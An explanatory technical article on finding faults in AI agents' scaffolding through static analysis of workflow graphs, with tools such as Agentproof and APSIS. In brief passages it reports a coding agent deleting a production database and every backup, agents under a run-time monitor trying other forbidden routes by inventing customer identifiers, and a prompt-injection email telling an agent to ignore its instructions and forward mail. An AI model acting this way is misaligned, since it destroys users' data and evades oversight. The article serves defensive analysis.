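# Finding behavioral gaps in AI agents before deployment by analyzing their scaffolding

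## What an agent's scaffolding is and what can be read from it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The model itself only produces text. The agent's scaffolding is the software that turns that text into actions, returns the results to the model and decides when to stop. Agents now write code and answer customers, so a mistake in the scaffolding can cost money or destroy data, and developers would like to find such mistakes before release. One way is static analysis, which examines code and configuration for faults without running the software.

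*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the scaffolding sends the user's request to the model, executes any actions the model specifies, and returns the results so that the model can continue. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven agents, most of them for programming, and defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning everything except the model. It treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms, but *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" only for assembling the agent before the first prompt, and "harness" for whatever operates afterwards. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) counts tools and the environment as separate from the harness. The widest sense is the most useful for finding faults, because any of these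 parts can contain one.

### The parts of a small agent

Take an agent that sorts and answers email for a small online shop. It decides whether a message is a question, a complaint or a refund request, looks up the order, writes a reply and, if the shop owes the customer money, pays it back. It has these parts:

- The model reads the message and produces text: a label, a draft reply or a request to use a tool.
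- Tools are the operations the model may request. The shop has four: read the inbox, look up an order, send a reply, issue a refund.
- Prompts are written instructions that go to the model with each call, for instance "never promise a delivery date".
- Shared state is the data that passes between steps, here the customer's message, the order record and the draft.
- Orchestration code calls the model, runs the tools and settles which step comes next.
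- Credentials are the keys with which the tools log in to the mail server and the payment service.
- Limits cap the work on one message, say at three drafts and two minutes.
- Approval points make the agent wait for a person, say before any refund above $50.

Everything after the first item is scaffolding, and in a commercial product it is nearly all of the code. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a community estimate that about 1.6% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is AI decision logic. The model in that system never accesses files or the network directly. It outputs a structured request, which the surrounding code parses, checks against the permission rules and only then executes. Any request from a manipulated model therefore still goes through the permission check.

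Prompts offer no such assurance. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox (an enclosure that the operating system enforces) a boundary. If the shop's prompt tells the model to ask before paying a refund but no code enforces this, an analyst should record the approval point as missing. Prompts are still worth reading because they may omit guidance the model needs. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes checking whether a prompt states which instructions the model should trust and when it should ask for clarification. Finding this guidance in a prompt is only weak evidence that the model will follow it.

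Tool definitions also differ in how much they reveal. Many services publish a structured list of operations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call external tools. An analyst can read each operation's name and arguments from this list. Developers can instead give the model a shell, a single tool that runs any command, and rely on the model's knowledge of ordinary command-line programs. The analyst then sees only one entry, and what the agent can do with it depends on which programs and credentials are on the machine.

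### Fixed workflows and free loops

The shop's developer could build this agent in two different ways. In a fixed workflow, the developer defines the steps in advance: classify, look up the order, draft, review, send, with a side branch for refunds. The model does the work inside each step and may pick a branch, but it cannot add a move that the developer did not define. The steps and the permitted moves between them form a workflow graph. Developers often build such graphs with an orchestration framework, a library such as LangGraph, AutoGen or CrewAI that connects models, tools and agents.

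A free loop doesn't fix the order of steps in advance. The code calls the model, runs whichever tool the model requests, adds the result to the conversation and repeats until the model returns no tool call or the run hits a limit. Claude Code has a loop of this kind at its core.

Real designs fall along the whole range. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source programming agents. Agentless is at one end, with a fixed pipeline of ten stages and no feedback between them. In nine agents, at the other end, the model selects the tools and steers the work throughout. Prometheus falls in between, because the model picks tools freely within each step but coded conditions govern the moves between steps. It is the only one of the 13 whose control flow exists as a compiled graph that other software can inspect. Eight of the others use a plain "while" loop.

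Which design is more common depends on which systems are studied. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of their eleven systems runs on a general-purpose framework. But *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies of deployed agents. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. The case studies are few, and the balance may have shifted in the year since.

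*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent safety. Fifteen of them use methods that check an agent before it runs, and most of these methods need a finite workflow graph fixed in advance. They suit the shop's fixed workflow but are mostly unsuitable for a free-loop programming agent. In a free loop, the analyst has to assume that any tool call can follow any other, so static analysis can reveal little about their order.

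An analyst can still read the tools, the credentials behind them, the permission rules, the limits and the approval points from the scaffolding. Liu and colleagues report that in Claude Code, a rule that denies an action overrides a rule that asks the user, which overrides a rule that allows the action, and an action that no rule covers goes to the user. An analyst can establish this from the code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline of roughly 100 lines in Barbaste and colleagues' collection, has very little safety machinery, but an analyst can find its cost limit and step limit in the code.

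### How static analysis works, and where it stops

Scaffolding suits this kind of analysis because most of it is ordinary deterministic code. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) states that the control layer around a model always reaches the same decision given the same inputs and policy. The model's output is unpredictable, so an analyzer treats every move that the code permits as possible. This approach, called over-approximation, avoids missed faults but raises false alarms about moves that no model would ever make.

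*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes an example similar to the shop's agent. A developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority email but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent email still goes out, but normal-priority email silently stops after the drafting step. An analyzer that follows the connections between steps finds the dead end and prints the path to it.

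Other methods could miss this fault or find it late. Testing runs the agent on chosen inputs, so it finds the dead end only if someone includes a normal-priority message. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior from the running agent, and they have little reason to try a routine question about delivery. Run-time monitoring tracks the agent as it works and can block a bad action, but it can't detect this fault until a message takes this path.

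Static analysis also has blind spots. *ACaM* (2026), an analyzer that identifies an agent's capabilities from its source code, excludes three classes of code: code that modifies itself after deployment, compiled or remote components that the analyst cannot inspect, and code that hides its actions through obfuscation or by constructing them at run time. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) has similar limits in its analysis of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Its guarantee does not cover commands that a skill assembles from text fragments while it runs, or skills whose code is harmless but whose description leads the model to do something harmful.

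Some questions about code also depend on meaning, such as whether a function called "cleanup" destroys anything important. ACaM passes these few remaining questions to a language model but does not let the answers weaken any fact that the static analysis has established. That seems sensible, because the language model may be wrong.

### Behavioral gaps and their neighbors

A behavioral gap is a situation that the agent can reach but for which its scaffolding supplies no correct next step, limit or safeguard. The agent can reach a situation if some output from the model would lead it there through steps the code permits, whether or not that output is likely.

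The shop's agent could have many such gaps. Its refund branch might lead to a step that does not exist. The drafting and review steps might send a reply back and forth forever, or two steps might each wait for the other. The order lookup might time out with no code to handle the error. A large refund might go through without approval, or an agent that can't resolve a case might have no way to hand it to a person. The payment key might also give access to the shop's bank account, and text in a stranger's email might be able to influence how the agent uses the refund tool. Tools that look for these faults tend to specialize. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists analyzers for workflow structure, privileges, sandboxing and data exposure, and found none that checked whether a loop could repeat costly actions without an effective limit.

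A behavioral gap is different from a model error, in which the scaffolding offers sound options and the model chooses badly among them. If the shop's model labels a complaint as a question and both branches work, the scaffolding is not at fault, and reading it will not help find the error.

A behavioral gap also differs from an ordinary software bug, such as a function that misreads dates. The border is blurry, since a forgotten connection is a programming mistake too. The useful test is whether the fault lies in how the code guides or confines the agent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar but narrower distinction in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*. They collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks and kept the 783 in which the cause lay in the workflow's wired logic, excluding problems of configuration, environment and model quality. The definition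 of a behavioral gap also includes configuration, so a payment key with too much power counts even if every step is in order.

The third related concept is a vulnerability that needs an attacker, such as a flaw in the mail software that lets a specially crafted message take over the server. A behavioral gap can do harm without an attacker, as the dead end does, but it can also give an attacker an opening. Anthropic describes an email that tells the agent reading it to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The attacker supplies the text, and the gap is the route from an untrusted email to the sending tool with nothing in between. The same check may catch both mistakes and deliberate tampering. Xavier and colleagues use one set of graph checks for developers' errors and for workflows that someone has rewired to avoid an approval step.

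A harder case is an agent that deletes the wrong file with a tool it needs. Suppose the shop's agent also clears out old attachments, and the model picks this year's tax records. The model has made an error, but whether there is also a behavioral gap depends on how the scaffolding handles a wrong choice. If the owner can restore deleted files from a bin, or if a person confirms each deletion, the scaffolding has covered the situation and only the model's error remains. If the agent can immediately and permanently delete any file on the disk, the gap existed before the model chose a file, and an analyst could have reported it without guessing which one the model would delete.

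Chen and colleagues recount a similar incident on a larger scale. An agent in the programming tool Cursor was trying to fix a configuration error when it deleted a company's production database and every backup in seconds. The model chose badly, but the agent also held a credential with far more power than it needed, and no step required a person to confirm the deletion.

Someone has to specify which safeguards each action requires, so that the analysis can compare the scaffolding with that rule. Without such a rule, every model error would count as a behavioral gap, since the developer could always have added another safeguard. Xavier and colleagues distinguish dead ends, which are defects in any setting, from missing human approvals, which are defects only under a policy that requires approval. When they required a human step in all 18 workflows of their benchmark, 10 had none, and some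 of those 10 involved so little risk that a human step was arguably unnecessary. Whether the deleted file reveals a behavioral gap therefore depends on a rule such as "no permanent deletion without confirmation". If nobody has written such a rule, a report of a missing safeguard is the analyst's own judgment.

The word "behavioral" has a second meaning in this literature. Chen and colleagues call a bug "structural" if the layout of the graph alone reveals it, and "behavioral" if it depends on a step's declared properties. For example, two steps may write to the same slot of shared state at the same time. The graph looks fine, but one result may erase the other, depending on the merge rule declared for that slot. They estimate that about three quarters of workflow bugs are behavioral in this sense. Calling these bugs "step-level faults" avoids confusion with behavioral gaps, which may be visible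 in the layout or hidden in a step.

### Scoring a checker

Chen and colleagues tested their own analyzer, APSIS, on 135 faulty workflows and the repaired version of each. Their results for the separate frameworks add up to this count:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty workflows | 113 | 22 |
| Repaired workflows | 11 | 124 |

APSIS's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, was 91% (113 of 124). Its recall, the share of real faults that it finds, was 84% (113 of 135). Its false-positive rate, the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, was 8% (11 of 135). A checker can do well on one measure and poorly on another. When the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V4 to judge the same workflows, it flagged 88% of the faulty ones, more than APSIS did, but also 67% of the repaired ones.

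Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. Half of the workflows in this test were faulty by design. If only 100 in 1,000 were faulty, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, APSIS would raise about 84 correct alarms and 73 false ones, so its precision would drop to a little over half. The test also included only faults that left a visible trace in the workflow graph. The 84% recall is therefore a share of the faults that static analysis could in principle find, and it doesn't measure how many of an agent's failures are of that kind.

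## What a check on the workflow graph can prove

Static analysis is best at finding faults like the email agent's dead end, because they depend only on which steps connect to which. To find them, an analyzer needs a graph that matches the code and a definition of a sound graph. Xavier and colleagues supply both in Agentproof, and add a way to check rules about the order of steps. The mathematics is simple and solid, but it is harder to know how much we can conclude about the agent itself from a clean result.

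### From framework code to a graph

Orchestration frameworks describe workflows differently, so Agentproof has a separate extractor for each of the four it covers. LangGraph workflows are the easiest to extract. The *Graph API* documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, describes a workflow as shared state, nodes that do the work, and fixed or conditional edges between them. The developer declares the nodes and edges in code, and the extractor reads them from the compiled graph.

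The other three take more inference:

- In CrewAI, the developer writes a list of tasks. If the tasks run in sequence, the extractor draws an edge from each task to the next. If a manager hands them out, it draws edges from the manager. It also adds an edge wherever one task depends on another's output.
- In AutoGen, agents hold a group chat, and the order of speakers defines the graph. When they take turns in a circle, the last speaker connects back to the first.
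- In Google ADK, the developer nests agents inside containers that run them in sequence, in parallel or in a loop. The extractor walks through this tree and flattens it into chains, forks and loops.

Where a framework has no explicit start or end, the extractor adds one. It converts each workflow into an intermediate representation, so one set of checks works for all four frameworks. This conversion provides most of Agentproof's practical value. Xavier and colleagues concede that a short script could find dead ends in a graph that had already been extracted. The older alternative is to describe the workflow by hand for a general-purpose model checker, a program that explores every state of a formal model. That description takes about 60 lines for the email agent.

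### The definition and five checks

Agentproof defines a workflow graph as G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f), where:

- V is a finite set of nodes, and E is a set of directed edges between them.
- κ_V gives each node one of eight kinds: entry, exit, tool, model call, router, human, subgraph or pass-through.
- κ_E gives each edge one of four kinds: direct, conditional, parallel or loop.
- T gives the names of the tools at each node. Only tool nodes can have any.
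- v₀ is the single entry node, and V_f is the set of exit nodes.

Most of the work rests on two sets. Reach(v₀) contains every node that some path from the entry leads to, and the analyzer finds it by following edges forward. RevReach(V_f) contains every node from which some path leads to an exit, and the analyzer finds it by following edges backward from the exits. Leaving aside human approval, there are five checks:

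- Exit reachability: every exit is in Reach(v₀).
- Reverse reachability: every node in Reach(v₀) is also in RevReach(V_f), so a run can't enter a region with no way out.
- Dead ends: every node except an exit has at least one outgoing edge.
- Router shape: every edge out of a router is conditional.
- Tool declaration: every tool node names at least one tool.

Router shape and tool declaration are checks on labels and prove little about behavior. Reverse reachability is the strongest of the five checks, but it only proves that an exit stays possible. A loop between drafting and reviewing passes if it has a way out, even if the model never takes it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* addresses the separate question of whether anything limits the number of rounds.

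The definitions can also miss a step that the workflow never reaches. Suppose the shop's review step loses its incoming edge but still leads to the sending step. The exit is reachable, no reachable step is stuck, and the review step has an outgoing edge, so all five checks pass even though no message is ever reviewed.

### The email example by hand

The faulty email workflow has eight nodes and seven edges. In one layout that fits the description, the start leads to a classifier and then to a router, which branches to an urgent handler and a normal handler. The urgent handler leads to the sending step and then the end. The normal handler leads to the new drafting step, which has no outgoing edge.

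| Node | Reachable from the start | Can reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| start | yes | yes |
| classify | yes | yes |
| router | yes | yes |
| urgent handler | yes | yes |
| send | yes | yes |
| end | yes | yes |
| normal handler | yes | no |
| draft response | yes | no |

Following edges forward from the start reaches all eight nodes. Following them backward from the end reaches all but the normal handler and the drafting step, so those two have no path to the end. The dead-end check flags only the drafting step, because the normal handler has an outgoing edge, even though that edge leads only to the drafting step.

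The analyzer produces the witness path by searching from the start to the stuck node and printing the route: start, classify, router, normal handler, draft response. The developer can confirm the fault by reading these five names. Adding an edge from the drafting step to the sending step puts both trapped nodes in the backward set, and the check passes.

Exit reachability alone would have missed this fault, because urgent messages do reach the end.

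### Rules about order

Some requirements concern the history of a run, for example "a draft must be followed by review". The graph alone cannot show whether a run meets this requirement, because the same sending step may follow a review on one route but not on another. A small automaton can track what has happened so far. Agentproof's automaton for this rule starts in *idle*, moves to *waiting* when a draft occurs, and returns to *idle* when a review occurs. If a second draft occurs while it is in *waiting*, it moves to *violated* and stays there.

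The analyzer then explores the graph and the automaton together. Instead of visiting nodes, it visits pairs of a node and an automaton state. Take a workflow that drafts a reply and comes to a router, which either sends the draft to review or, for simple questions, straight to the sending step. The search finds eight pairs:

- (start, idle), (draft, waiting), (router, waiting)
- (review, idle), (send, idle), (end, idle)
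- (send, waiting), (end, waiting)

The sending step now appears twice, once after a review and once without one. If any pair contained *violated*, the analyzer would trace the route back to the start and print it as a witness path. The number of pairs can't exceed the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, here 18, so the search takes little compute.

But no pair here contains *violated*, so the rule passes even though simple questions skip review. As Xavier and colleagues define it, the automaton reports a violation only when a second draft comes before a review, so it misses a run that ends while still waiting. It also reports a violation if the agent rewrites a draft once and then has it reviewed, which the English rule allows. Treating (end, waiting) as a violation would fix the missed case.

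Another of their policies is meant to ensure that software deployments have approval, but it requires an approval at some point after the deployment rather than before it. Their rule language has no operator for earlier events.

These slips matter because the proof covers only the formal rule. Dantas and colleagues consider translating English into formal rules the bottleneck of the whole field. In one benchmark they cite, GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but a person still has to check that the formal rule matches what the team meant.

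### What the evaluation measured

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects. Two of these had dead ends. A brainstorming chat in which agents take turns forever had an exit that no run could reach. A debate moderator had unconditional edges out of a router, and a data-cleaning step declared no tools. Agentproof found all these defects and raised no false structural alarms.

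They also wrote 15 order policies, such as "never delete a database table" and "anonymize personal data within three steps of fetching it". All 15 fit the rule language, which is unsurprising because the same team designed it, as they acknowledge. To compare the graph search with testing, they generated ten random runs of each workflow. For the two main rule types, the search found every violation that had appeared in the runs, plus one in a workflow where all ten runs had missed the faulty path.

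The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, and real workflows are far smaller, so speed is not a concern.

The figure of 5 in 18 measures detection, not how often developers make such mistakes, because the researchers chose which defects to include. The test was also easy, since the same people planted the defects and wrote the checks. The extractors recovered every node and edge in 27 small examples, but these were built from stubs, simplified stand-ins for the real framework objects, and real projects are messier. Dantas and colleagues give a certainty rating of "very low", the bottom grade on a scale borrowed from medicine, to the evidence that such checks find structural defects in under a second.

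How common these faults are in practice is disputed. *Lean4Agent* (2026) argues that advanced models now rarely make structural mistakes, which makes workflow linters less useful. Chen and colleagues collected hundreds of bug reports, which show that wiring faults occur but not how often. If models write more of the workflows, forgotten connections may well become rarer. Order rules would still be useful, because they encode a policy that the workflow's author may not know.

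### From a clean graph to a well-behaved agent

If a workflow graph passes a check that expresses the right requirement, the agent cannot violate that requirement as long as four assumptions hold: the extracted graph matches the code, the framework runs the graph as modeled, the graph stays the same during a run, and every effect on the outside world passes through a modeled step. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

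**The extracted graph matches the code.** LangChain's *Command in LangGraph to build edgeless graphs & multi-agent workflows* announced a feature that lets a step choose its successor while it runs, with no declared edge. An extractor that reads only declared edges will miss such routes. The check might then report a dead end that doesn't exist, which wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. Much worse, it might pass a workflow because the one dangerous route is missing from the graph. Over-approximation avoids missed faults only if the graph contains every possible move. To ensure this, an extractor could draw an edge from each such step to every other step, but that would produce many false alarms.

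*AgentFlow* (2026) confirms that ordinary analysis tools struggle to recover an agent's connections, because developers express many of them through framework-specific constructors, tool markers and handoff declarations. AgentFlow has dedicated support for five frameworks. On a collection of 5,399 real agent programs, it recovered more components and dependencies than earlier tools, but this comparison doesn't show how many connections are still missing.

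Agentproof assumes, without checking, that the framework runs the graph as modeled, but LangGraph's jumps have surprised some users. In the forum thread *Is Command on JS/TS langgraph?*, juansanuy describes a jump to the end of the workflow that did not stop the remaining steps. The reply explained that this was expected, because a jump does not cancel the fixed edges. In another thread, *Tool function return Command with goto variable cause parallel running*, LangGraph followed both a tool's jump and the fixed edge at once. If a developer or an extractor treats a jump as replacing the fixed edges, the resulting model will differ from the graph that runs.

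Parallel work can cause subtler problems even when a graph has all the right edges, and Agentproof can miss them because it models a run as a single sequence of steps. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) showed that the effects of tool calls can occur out of order in LangGraph's standard tool-running component. It also reproduced a silent lost update, in which one write erases another, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

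**The check assumes that the graph stays the same during a run**, but some libraries let it change. AgentKit's *Dynamic Components* describes how a developer can add or remove nodes while the agent works, for instance depending on the model's answer to a yes-or-no question. The library discards the changes after each pass through the graph, but a check before release does not examine the modified version.

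One solution is to check each new graph before it runs. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), a planning model writes a workflow at run time, and the system executes it only after a parser and a static validator accept it. The workflow then has the same guarantees as one that a person wrote in advance, but the team has to ship the checker with the agent and decide what happens when a plan fails the check. Changes that developers make after release raise a similar problem on a longer timescale.

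**Every effect passes through a modeled step.** I would expect this premise to fail most often in ordinary code.

A LangGraph node is an ordinary function, so a developer can call a payment service inside a step that the graph lists as a model call. By definition, only tool nodes carry tool names, so no rule about tools can detect that call. Tool names can also mislead. A rule that forbids the tool "drop_table" passes even if the agent has a general tool called "run_query" that can execute the same command.

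An alarm is therefore more trustworthy than a pass, because it comes with a witness path that a developer can compare with the code in a minute. A pass depends on all four premises being true.

### Agents that run in a free loop

For a free-loop agent, the graph is tiny. The model step has an edge to each tool and one to the end, and each tool has an edge back to the model. With the shop's four tools, this graph allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, different sequences of ten tool calls.

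The reachability checks always pass on such a graph, because every tool returns to the model and the model can always stop. A rule about the sequence of tool calls, such as "look up the order before paying a refund", always fails, because the graph contains a route straight to the refund tool. The developer learns nothing about this particular agent from either result.

A few checks still work. An analyst can check a rule that forbids a tool outright just by reading the list of tools. An analyst can also verify that all routes from the model to the tools run through the same piece of code, such as a permission check or a step counter. If that code blocks refunds until a lookup has succeeded, the rule that a lookup must come before a refund holds. To prove this, the analyzer must include the condition in its model of the workflow and track whether a lookup has succeeded.

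*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) proposes modeling the code around the language model as a finite-state machine, which is a fixed set of situations with defined moves between them. It treats the language model as a non-deterministic oracle that may make any permitted choice. Any property the analysis proves therefore holds whichever permitted choices the model makes, and the proof needs no theory of how the model thinks. The paper supplies 23 rule templates, including a backward-looking one that requires a human approval directly before any high-risk tool call.

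However, Fang ran an agent on 15 synthetic scenarios and checked the recorded runs afterward, so the experiment did not test this idea before deployment. The best version scored 86.67% and simple conditions checked at each action scored 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version that verified the agent's components separately and combined the results scored only 26.67%. Someone also has to map the agent's events to states by hand for each new framework. The oracle is a sound way to model an agent, but these results don't show that it finds faults in scaffolding.

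For agents that plan as they go, Dantas and colleagues recommend run-time monitoring over static checks. They say most deployed agents work this way, though predefined workflows dominated the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production*. But in one study they review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions of two small open models, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept trying other forbidden routes, for example by inventing customer identifiers. If a developer can put the required order of steps into code, this avoids some of these failures because the agent has a permitted route to follow.

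### Several agents at once

Agentproof's search takes little compute because it follows one step at a time. This also holds for a group chat in which agents take turns. When agents act simultaneously, the analyzer has to consider every combination of their positions. Ten agents with eight steps each have 8¹⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

Dantas and colleagues explain that standard checks on a single agent take time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, but that for several agents running together, the same problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their combined descriptions. Nobody knows how to solve PSPACE-complete problems efficiently in general. Small systems may still be manageable, since this result describes the worst case.

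Questions about strategy can be harder still, such as whether two agents could together force a payment through, whatever the others do. A basic version of this question is tractable if every agent can see the full state of the system, but undecidable if agents have only partial information and remember everything they have seen. Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Dantas and colleagues consider the partial-information case the realistic one, because language-model agents do not see each other's internal reasoning. The undecidability result does not extend to simpler questions, such as whether a finite system can reach a particular bad state.

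The two multi-agent studies in their review avoid the problem by representing the whole system as a single automaton. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, the developer instead writes one description of all the messages between the agents, and the system derives each agent's program from it. The derived programs cannot deadlock, so there is no need to search their joint positions for a deadlock. The guarantee does not yet cover a model call that never returns.

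## Missing connections, wrong routes and lost data

Agentproof's graph shows which steps connect, but not what each step needs or what happens to the data that step writes. Many faults in the connections between steps depend on that missing information. Chen and colleagues' analyzer, APSIS, adds this information to the graph. Its test covered 270 workflows, compared with Agentproof's 18, so it gives a better idea of how well such checks work.

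### Six faults in the joins

Suppose the shop's email agent now runs some steps in parallel and hands refunds to a separate workflow. Six things can go wrong where the steps meet:

- A starved step never becomes ready to run, because no connection supplies an input it needs or because it waits for earlier steps that can't all finish.
- A missing route target is a destination that a router or a jump may name but that does not exist or is not on the router's list.
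- A dead-end branch has no path to an exit, although another branch of the same router does. The forgotten edge in the email example creates one.
- A mistyped handoff passes on a value that the receiving step cannot accept, such as plain text where it expects an order record.
- A lost update occurs when two steps that may run at the same time write to the same slot of shared state, and the slot has no rule for combining the results.
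- An unwired subflow is a nested workflow that never receives an input it requires.

One wrong word can produce a missing route target. In this LangGraph code, the developer registers the review step under one name and jumps to another:

```python
builder.add_node("review_draft", review)

def draft_reply(state):
    return Command(goto="review")    # no step has this name
```

A lost update needs no typing mistake at all. Here two steps start together, and each writes a note about the same order:

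```python
class State(TypedDict):
    notes: list                      # no merge rule

def look_up_order(state):
    return {"notes": ["paid on 3 May"]}

def check_stock(state):
    return {"notes": ["sold out"]}

builder.add_edge(START, "look_up_order")
builder.add_edge(START, "check_stock")
```

The fix is a merge rule, which LangGraph calls a reducer. If the developer declares the slot as `notes: Annotated[list, operator.add]`, LangGraph appends both notes to one list.

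An unwired subflow is hard to notice because each workflow looks complete when a developer reads it alone:

```
classify ---> refund workflow ---> send reply
                needs: message        (connected)
                needs: order number   (nothing connected)
```

Some lost updates cause an error, while others are silent. LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains that two writes to a slot without a merge rule stop the run with an error if they fall in the same round of execution. If they fall in different rounds, the later value replaces the earlier one. The lost update that Khan reproduced in ByteDance's deer-flow was silent. Users could see a to-do list while the agent worked, but it vanished at the end because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value. The two steps ran one after the other, so a check that looks only for parallel writes would miss this bug.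 A merge rule fixed it, but then clashed with a LangChain component that declared the same slot with a different type.

Khan found 34 outside projects whose issues or pull requests mention LangGraph's error. That count can't include silent losses, which produce no message to search for. The problem also occurs in Letta, a system that gives agents long-term memory and lets several of them edit one block of text. When Khan had four agents add to a shared plan at the same time, 18 of 24 additions disappeared over six rounds.

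### How APSIS represents a workflow

APSIS has a separate translator for each of six frameworks. The translator reads the workflow object that the framework has built and converts it into an intermediate representation, which Chen and colleagues define as W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ):

- V is the set of steps, each with its inputs and outputs.
- E is the set of edges. An edge may carry data, pass control, represent one branch of a router, attach a tool, hand over to another agent or call a nested workflow.
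- Σ is the set of shared-state slots, each with its merge rule.
- κ gives each step a kind, such as agent, tool, router or human.
- λ attaches labels to steps and edges, for instance whether an input is mandatory, which destinations a router may return or what role an agent has.

Agentproof's graph has close counterparts of V, E and κ. The additions are the slots with their merge rules and most of the labels.

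The representation also records how the framework schedules steps and passes data, because the same connection between steps can work in one framework and fail in another. For example, visual workflow builders convert some values automatically, so a type mismatch there may be harmless.

In LangGraph, if two branches of different lengths meet at one step and the developer has drawn a separate edge from each, the step runs twice. It runs first when the shorter branch arrives, without the longer branch's data, and again when the longer branch arrives. APSIS found this fault in SurfSense, an open-source project, and in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. The fix is a barrier, a connection that makes the step wait for all its predecessors.

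When the translator cannot determine where an edge leads, APSIS assumes the edge is unsafe. This is the over-approximation described earlier, and it produces false alarms.

### Faults as logical rules

APSIS then compares the representation with a catalog of fault patterns. Each pattern is a Horn clause, a rule of the form "there is a fault if all these conditions hold". The rule's variables stand for particular steps, edges or slots, so a match also shows where the fault is. Developers can describe a new kind of fault by writing another rule.

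The catalog has twelve detectors in six categories. The table also gives APSIS's results on the benchmark, first with rules that use only connections and data types and then with the full set.

| Category | What the detectors flag | Recall without labels | Recall with labels | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | a starved step; a loop with no valid exit | 24% | 81% | 5% |
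| Broken data handoffs | a value that the receiver can't accept | 79% | 84% | 0% |
| Misrouted dispatch | a missing route target; a step that runs even if the router chose another branch; a dead-end branch | 64% | 88% | 20% |
| Corrupted shared state | parallel writes with no merge rule; two steps that use the same changeable object; a read that may come before the write it needs | 31% | 81% | 6% |
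| Unwired subflows | a nested workflow without a required input | 77% | 85% | 8% |
| Role and interrupt violations | a coordinator that has tools; a pause for human input in the wrong place | 78% | 89% | 11% |

**The lost update in NVIDIA's toolkit.** One of the example workflows in the NeMo Agent Toolkit splits a batch into parts, summarizes them in parallel and collects the results in a slot called `summaries`. The main rule for lost updates amounts to this:

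```
fault(c)  if  u writes to c,  v writes to c,
              u and v are concurrent,
              and c keeps only the last value

u and v are concurrent  if  they are different steps,
              no path leads from u to v,
              and no path leads from v to u
```

The translator records that each parallel summarizing step writes to `summaries`. The developer declared this slot as a plain list with no merge rule, so the translator marks it as keeping only the last value. No path connects one of these steps to another, so they count as concurrent. `summaries` therefore meets every condition for c, and APSIS reports it.

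The workflow compiles without errors and fails only on batches large enough to cause parallel writes, so a quick test with a small batch would pass. Chen and colleagues write that one summary may silently overwrite another or the run may abort. LangChain's documentation suggests that the run usually aborts when the writes fall in the same round. The maintainers added a merge rule.

This definition of "concurrent" is broad. Suppose the shop's router sends each message to either the urgent handler or the normal handler, and both handlers write to the `draft` slot. Neither handler has a path to the other, so they count as concurrent even though only one runs for each message. Taken literally, the rule would flag this workflow even though it is sound.

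**The missing route in LangChain.** LangChain's function `create_agent` builds a loop in which a model step is followed by a router. The router returns the name of the next step, and a path map lists the names it may return. The rule reports a fault if a router can return a name that doesn't resolve to a destination. In the default configuration, APSIS found this mismatch:

```
router may return:   tools, end, model
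path map contains:   tools, end
unresolved:          model
```

The router returns "model" when every pending tool call already has a result, for instance because an added component supplied a cached one, and the run then crashes. A test would have to combine the default configuration with such a component to trigger the crash, whereas the static check only has to compare two lists.

However, the check has to use the right list. A step called "model" does exist, so an analyzer that searched all the workflow's steps for that name would find nothing wrong. The maintainers added the missing route. This bug also shows that a free-loop agent can have wiring faults, even though its graph reveals little about the order of its tool calls.

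### Where the test cases came from

Chen and colleagues collected 861 bug reports and based the six categories on 31 of them, which they chose for the popularity and diversity of the discussions.

The benchmark includes only bugs that could be reproduced in a minimal workflow and for which the maintainers had accepted a fix. It pairs each faulty workflow with its repaired version, so to score well an analyzer has to respond to the small difference between the two rather than flag every workflow that looks complicated.

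The selection also makes the test easier because it leaves out faults with no trace in the graph and favors minimal examples, which are easier to translate than large applications. The paper does not say whether the benchmark includes any of the 31 reports that shaped the rules. If it does, APSIS had an advantage on those cases.

Two larger collections of bug reports show how selective this one is. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) studies 5,669 bug reports from only five frameworks and identifies 22 root causes. Many of the bugs come from the use of programming interfaces, configuration, or the parsing and storage of data. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), memory and state problems make up 14.7% of the issues. That category includes parallel updates that overwrite one another, but also lost context and sessions that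 fail to load. Lost updates are therefore probably a small part of the problems in these systems, though they can be hard to notice.

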